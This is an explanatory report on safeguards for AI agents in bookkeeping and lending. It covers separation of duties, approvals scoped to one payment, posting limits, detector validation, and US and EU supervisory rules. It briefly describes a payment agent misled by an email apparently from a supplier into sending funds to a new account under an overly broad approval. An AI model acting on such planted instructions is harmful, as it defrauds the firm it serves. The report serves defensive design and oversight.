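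But correct arithmetic doesn't show that the accounting is correct. Suppose a customer pays 12,000 on 1 December for a year of support, and the agent records:

- Debit Cash 12,000
- Credit Sales 12,000

The entry balances, the cash agrees with the bank statement, and the source link opens the right invoice. The entry is still wrong, because the company has provided only one month of support by 31 December. It should have credited the 12,000 to Deferred income, a liability, and then moved 1,000 of that to Sales. Its profit for the year is 11,000 too high and its liabilities are 11,000 too low, and these errors offset each other, so the balance sheet still balances.

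To find this error, a person or a rule has to compare the service dates with the accounting period. A company can write such a rule for support contracts because their accounting treatment is settled. If the treatment is unclear, the case has to go to an accountant with authority over policy.

### Permissions, approvals and reversals

*AccountAgent* (2026) describes a system in which no single role can both record and approve a transaction. The access rules enforce this separation, so it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The system also logs each action with its time and the person or program responsible.

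A second copy of the same model is a weak approver, because it may repeat the first copy's mistake. Zhao and colleagues note that disagreement between models is informative only if the models are diverse enough. A human approver is a stronger check, provided she reads the documents instead of relying on the agent's summary.

When a person approves a payment by a language model agent, the approval should cover only that exact payment. For example, the person might approve a payment of 4,800 to a supplier, and the agent might then read an email, apparently from the supplier, that gives a new bank account. If the approval applies to "this week's supplier payments", the agent can change the account and send the money. To prevent this, the payment system should store the approved payee, account number, amount, currency and invoice number, and refuse the payment if any of them changes. The approval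 should also expire after one use, so that the agent can't pay the same bill twice.

Limits should apply to totals as well as single entries. If the agent may post up to 1,000 without approval and misreads 300 invoices of 900 each, it can misstate the accounts by as much as 270,000 without reaching its limit. A daily limit of 10,000 on the total would stop it after 11 postings. The company can also bar the agent from closed periods and from accounts it has no reason to use.

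To undo a posted entry, the company should reverse it and keep the original on record. For the support contract, the reversal is:

- Debit Sales 12,000
- Credit Cash 12,000

The company then records the receipt again with a credit to Deferred income. The ledger shows the mistake, the correction and who made each. If the agent could delete the original entry instead, an auditor might never learn that the agent had misread the contract.

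Reversing an entry changes only the books. If the agent has sent 4,800 to a fraudster, a reversal doesn't bring the money back. The company should therefore require approval before the agent pays anyone. For small postings that move no money, it can leave more of the checking until afterwards.

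## Validating the safeguards and meeting supervisors' expectations

A lender should test its detectors, thresholds and review queues together before launch, using cases that differ from the training records in known ways. These safeguards protect the lender only if the decision system actually stops and waits for review when a case is flagged.

### A test plan

| Test | What the lender does | What the test can't show |
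|---|---|---|
| Later periods | Trains on loans made up to the end of 2022 and tests on loans from 2024 | Changes that haven't happened yet |
| Whole groups and products | Removes all self-employed applicants from training, then treats them as new | Whether the next new group will resemble this one |
| New categories | Adds an unknown type of income to copies of real applications | How such applicants would repay |
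| Crisis replay | Feeds in the records of 2020 day by day | How customers would have responded to different decisions |
| Shadow run | Runs the new system beside the existing one without acting on its output | Outcomes for applicants whom the existing process declines |
| Fallback rehearsal | Switches the model off on a working day | Whether staff could cope for a month |

In the test on later periods, the model may be trained only on what the lender knew by the training date. For example, if the test imitates a model trained on 31 December 2022, a loan from October 2022 that defaulted in 2024 has to count as a loan without a known outcome. Otherwise the training data includes information the lender did not yet have, and the test will overstate the model's performance.

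When the lender holds out a group, it has to remove the group from everything it fits to past data, including the detector, the calibration set and the software that fills in missing values. It should then compare the detector's flags with the model's errors. Suppose the model makes errors on 5% of familiar applicants, and the detector flags only 4% of each of two held-out groups. If the model's error rate is 5% in the first group and 15% in the second, the missing flags do little harm in the first, but the detector has missed most of the extra errors in the second. The lender should repeat the test with several groups and report the worst result as well as the average.

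Testers should enter new categories through the application form, before the software turns text into numbers. The test should also follow each case to the final action. If the detector flags an application but the system approves it anyway because the review queue is full, the safeguard has failed. For accounting software, the planted cases could include a contract that no policy covers and a transaction dated just after a rule change. As with planted journal entries, the results apply only to the kinds of novelty the testers thought of.

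In a crisis replay, the system receives each record on the day the lender originally received it. The lender can then count how many loans it would have made before anyone reacted. For example, a lender that makes 250 loans a week would make 2,000 under the old rules if the monitor took six weeks to raise an alarm and managers took two more weeks to act. The replay can also show whether the daily number of flags would have overwhelmed the reviewers. But it gets less realistic after the first changed decision, since a lender that had tightened its approvals in April 2020 would have had different borrowers in May.

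A shadow run tests the system on current cases. If the detector is set to wrongly flag 1% of familiar applicants, 10,000 familiar applications should produce about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of 10. If there are 150 flags, either the calibration set no longer represents familiar applicants or unfamiliar applicants have arrived, and reading a sample of the files can help show which. Staff shouldn't see the new system's output during the run, because it could influence the decisions it will be compared with.

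In a shadow run, the lender sees outcomes only for applicants whom the existing process approves (the selective labels problem), so it still needs to approve a few applicants at random.

To rehearse the fallback, the lender switches off the model, at first for a small share of applications. It records how long the switch takes, how many decisions the model makes after the order to stop, and how many cases get lost or are processed twice. It should also disable the detector while the model keeps running, because software that reads a missing score as zero would treat every applicant as familiar.

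### Why the threshold has to come first

Suppose a lender calibrates its detector on familiar applicants and sets the cutoff at 6, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. It then tests the detector on held-out platform workers. Most of them score about 4, so the detector catches 10% of them. After seeing this result, the analyst lowers the cutoff to 3.5 and reports that the detector catches 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

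The analyst got the 80% figure by fitting the cutoff to platform workers after seeing their scores, which isn't possible for a truly new group. If that group's members mostly score about 2.5, the detector might catch only 20% of them.

Using the test's own unfamiliar cases to choose between detectors has the same effect. If 20 useless detectors each flag a random 10% of all cases, each will flag five of 50 unfamiliar cases on average, but the best of the 20 will flag about nine by luck. A report that gives only that detector's result would show a detection rate of 18%, even though the detector flags cases at random.

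The main published results for CALD and for Schreyer and colleagues' autoencoder have this weakness.

The lender can use some held-out groups to develop the detector and keep others for the final test. It fixes the method and cutoff in writing before it looks at the final groups, and it uses those groups only once. If it has only five groups, it can tune on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. Likewise, a monitor that the lender adjusted until it caught the pandemic needs to be tested on a different downturn.

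### The risk–coverage curve

A detection rate doesn't tell the lender how many cases it can safely automate. A risk–coverage curve does this more directly. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides by itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. To draw the curve, the lender sorts test cases with known outcomes from most to least familiar and calculates the error rate at each level of coverage. Here is an example with 1,000 cases:

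| Cases automated | Errors | Error rate | Errors expected with a useless detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 (5%) |
| Most familiar 800 | 24 | 3% | 40 (5%) |
| Most familiar 600 | 12 | 2% | 30 (5%) |

A useless detector sends a random selection of cases to reviewers, so the error rate among the rest stays at about 5%. The expected number of errors in the remaining 800 cases would then be 40, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The actual number, 24, is far too low to be luck.

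The differences between the rows show that the 200 least familiar cases contain 26 errors (13%) and the next 200 contain 12 (6%). If reviewers make errors on 10% of the cases they receive, sending them the first 200 replaces 26 errors with 20 and lowers the total from 50 to 44. Sending the next 200 as well replaces 12 errors with 20 and raises the total to 52, which is worse than automating everything. A curve that leaves out the reviewers' errors would make the lowest coverage look best.

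The lender should weight errors by their cost. It should also draw separate curves for important groups, because an overall error rate of 3% could combine a rate of 2% for salaried applicants with 12% for the self-employed.

The lender needs to draw the curve for later periods and held-out groups as well as for a random sample of familiar cases. On the random sample, ranking by the model's own confidence may produce a better curve than ranking by a detector's score, because many errors occur among borderline applicants. That advantage may disappear with unfamiliar applicants.

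### How newer models perform under shift

Published tests can help a lender choose which models to try. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models without further training. The models' AUROC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on new cases than on familiar ones.

| Dataset | How the new cases differ | Training cases | Familiar test cases | New test cases | Gap |
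|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | A different share of borrowers repay | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 | Intermediate |
| Children's blood lead | Household poverty level | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 | Largest |
| Voter turnout | Southern US states | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 | Smallest |

On the credit data, the models' AUROC for familiar borrowers was between 0.70 and 0.74. Mitra declined the most, while the two versions of TabICL did best on the new borrowers.

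The credit result is imprecise because there were only 278 familiar test cases. At an AUROC of 0.72, the standard error is about 3 points if half the borrowers repay, and larger if the split is uneven. Even 3 points is nearly as large as the whole spread between the models. A change in the share of borrowers who repay wouldn't by itself affect AUROC, apart from chance, so if the fall is real, the borrowers must also have changed in some other way.

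Small gaps in AUROC don't show that the predicted risks were right. Halving every predicted default risk leaves AUROC unchanged, but a lender that used the halved predictions to set prices would lose money.

Loza and colleagues conclude that all the models got worse under shift, although in a few of their results a model did slightly better on new cases. They didn't test ordinary tree ensembles for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether a lender should switch to a foundation model. Size is another obstacle, since Mitra accepted at most 10,000 training rows and the voter turnout results leave out two models that needed too much computing power.

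*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), which has some relevance to house prices, compared an additive model with LightGBM, a widely used tree ensemble. An additive model adds up fitted curves for each field and, in this study, surfaces for each pair of fields, so people can inspect what it has learned. A search program looked for regions of each dataset that were hard to predict from the rest. The researchers then trained both models without those regions and tested the models on them.

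The additive model's accuracy fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets, including all four on house prices. For Miami homes, its R² (the share of the variation in prices explained) fell by 0.76, compared with 1.22 for LightGBM. Both falls are very large, so even the additive model predicted prices poorly for the withheld homes. Two datasets account for more than 60% of the additive model's total advantage. The researchers also excluded 13 datasets on which neither model did better than predicting the average.

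None of the datasets concerns decisions on credit, payments or ledgers. The study also doesn't cover concept shift, such as the change in house prices that Zillow faced.

### American guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

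The guidance covers three kinds of check that bear on unfamiliar cases:

- Validation assesses whether a model works as expected and where its limits are, generally before first use. If a bank needs the model sooner, it can restrict the model's use or watch it more closely. Applying a model beyond its original purpose, such as using a personal-loan model for car loans, calls for further analysis.
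- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the differences persist and exceed the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works after changes in products, clients, data or markets.

The guidance mentions tests on later periods as one option but doesn't require any particular test. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules that aren't based on statistical theory, so the guidance covers a credit-scoring model and probably a distance-based detector, but not a simple range check.

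SR 26-2 isn't enforceable in itself, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. But supervisors may still act, according to a footnote, if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Calling the document "guidance" may not settle its legal status either. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the US Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

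### Later action on generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which includes the bookkeeping agents described earlier. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their existing risk management. The accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. It also announced that the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

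Examiners soon began asking about these systems anyway. In June, unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said examiners were asking about kill switches and plans for failures. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that supervisors were asking how banks limit agents' authority and track their decisions.

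OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners on 4 November. The title is the US government's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It bases the strength of controls on the harm a failure could do, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* predicts closer attention to payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds.

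Under the OCC's framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates or instructions, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For the most consequential uses, banks may also test how they would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover.

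The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from it isn't enough to justify a formal supervisory finding. Existing laws on lending and payments still apply when an AI system makes the decision.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties. It classifies AI systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set their credit score as high-risk. This category does not cover lending to companies.

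The Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and to withstand errors and faults as well as possible, including those from its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after launch, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs distort later training data, as can happen when a lender's model learns only from applicants the lender approved. The developer must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or specifically require a detector for unfamiliar cases.

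The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. A lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't require a person to approve every loan, but data protection law separately restricts some fully automated decisions.

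The Act exempts AI systems used to detect financial fraud from the high-risk category that covers credit scoring. A bank could therefore have these duties for its loan model but not for the model that screens card payments for fraud. If one system did both, the exemption presumably wouldn't cover the credit scoring.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

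### Law, guidance and good practice

| Source | Status | If a firm departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Law, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Authorities can impose penalties |
| American rules on reasons for credit denial | Law, already in force | Regulators or applicants can take action |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance for banks | No criticism for that alone, but supervisors can act on unsafe practices or violations of law |
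| OCC framework of November 2026 | Guide for examiners | Not enough for a formal finding |
| Group hold-outs, crisis replays and risk–coverage curves | Good practice | No direct legal consequence, but the firm may not know whether its safeguards work |

Auditors have their own professional standards, such as ISA 240 on testing journal entries. A company that isn't a bank and uses an agent only for bookkeeping falls outside both SR 26-2 and the OCC framework, but it is still responsible for its accounts.

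Whichever rules apply, the firm should keep a dated record of each test. The record should include the versions of the model and data, the groups held out, the threshold and the date it was set. It should also list every failure, with the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk and any limit placed on the system as a result. For example, if a lender never tested its model on platform workers, it should record that and have the system send their applications to a person.
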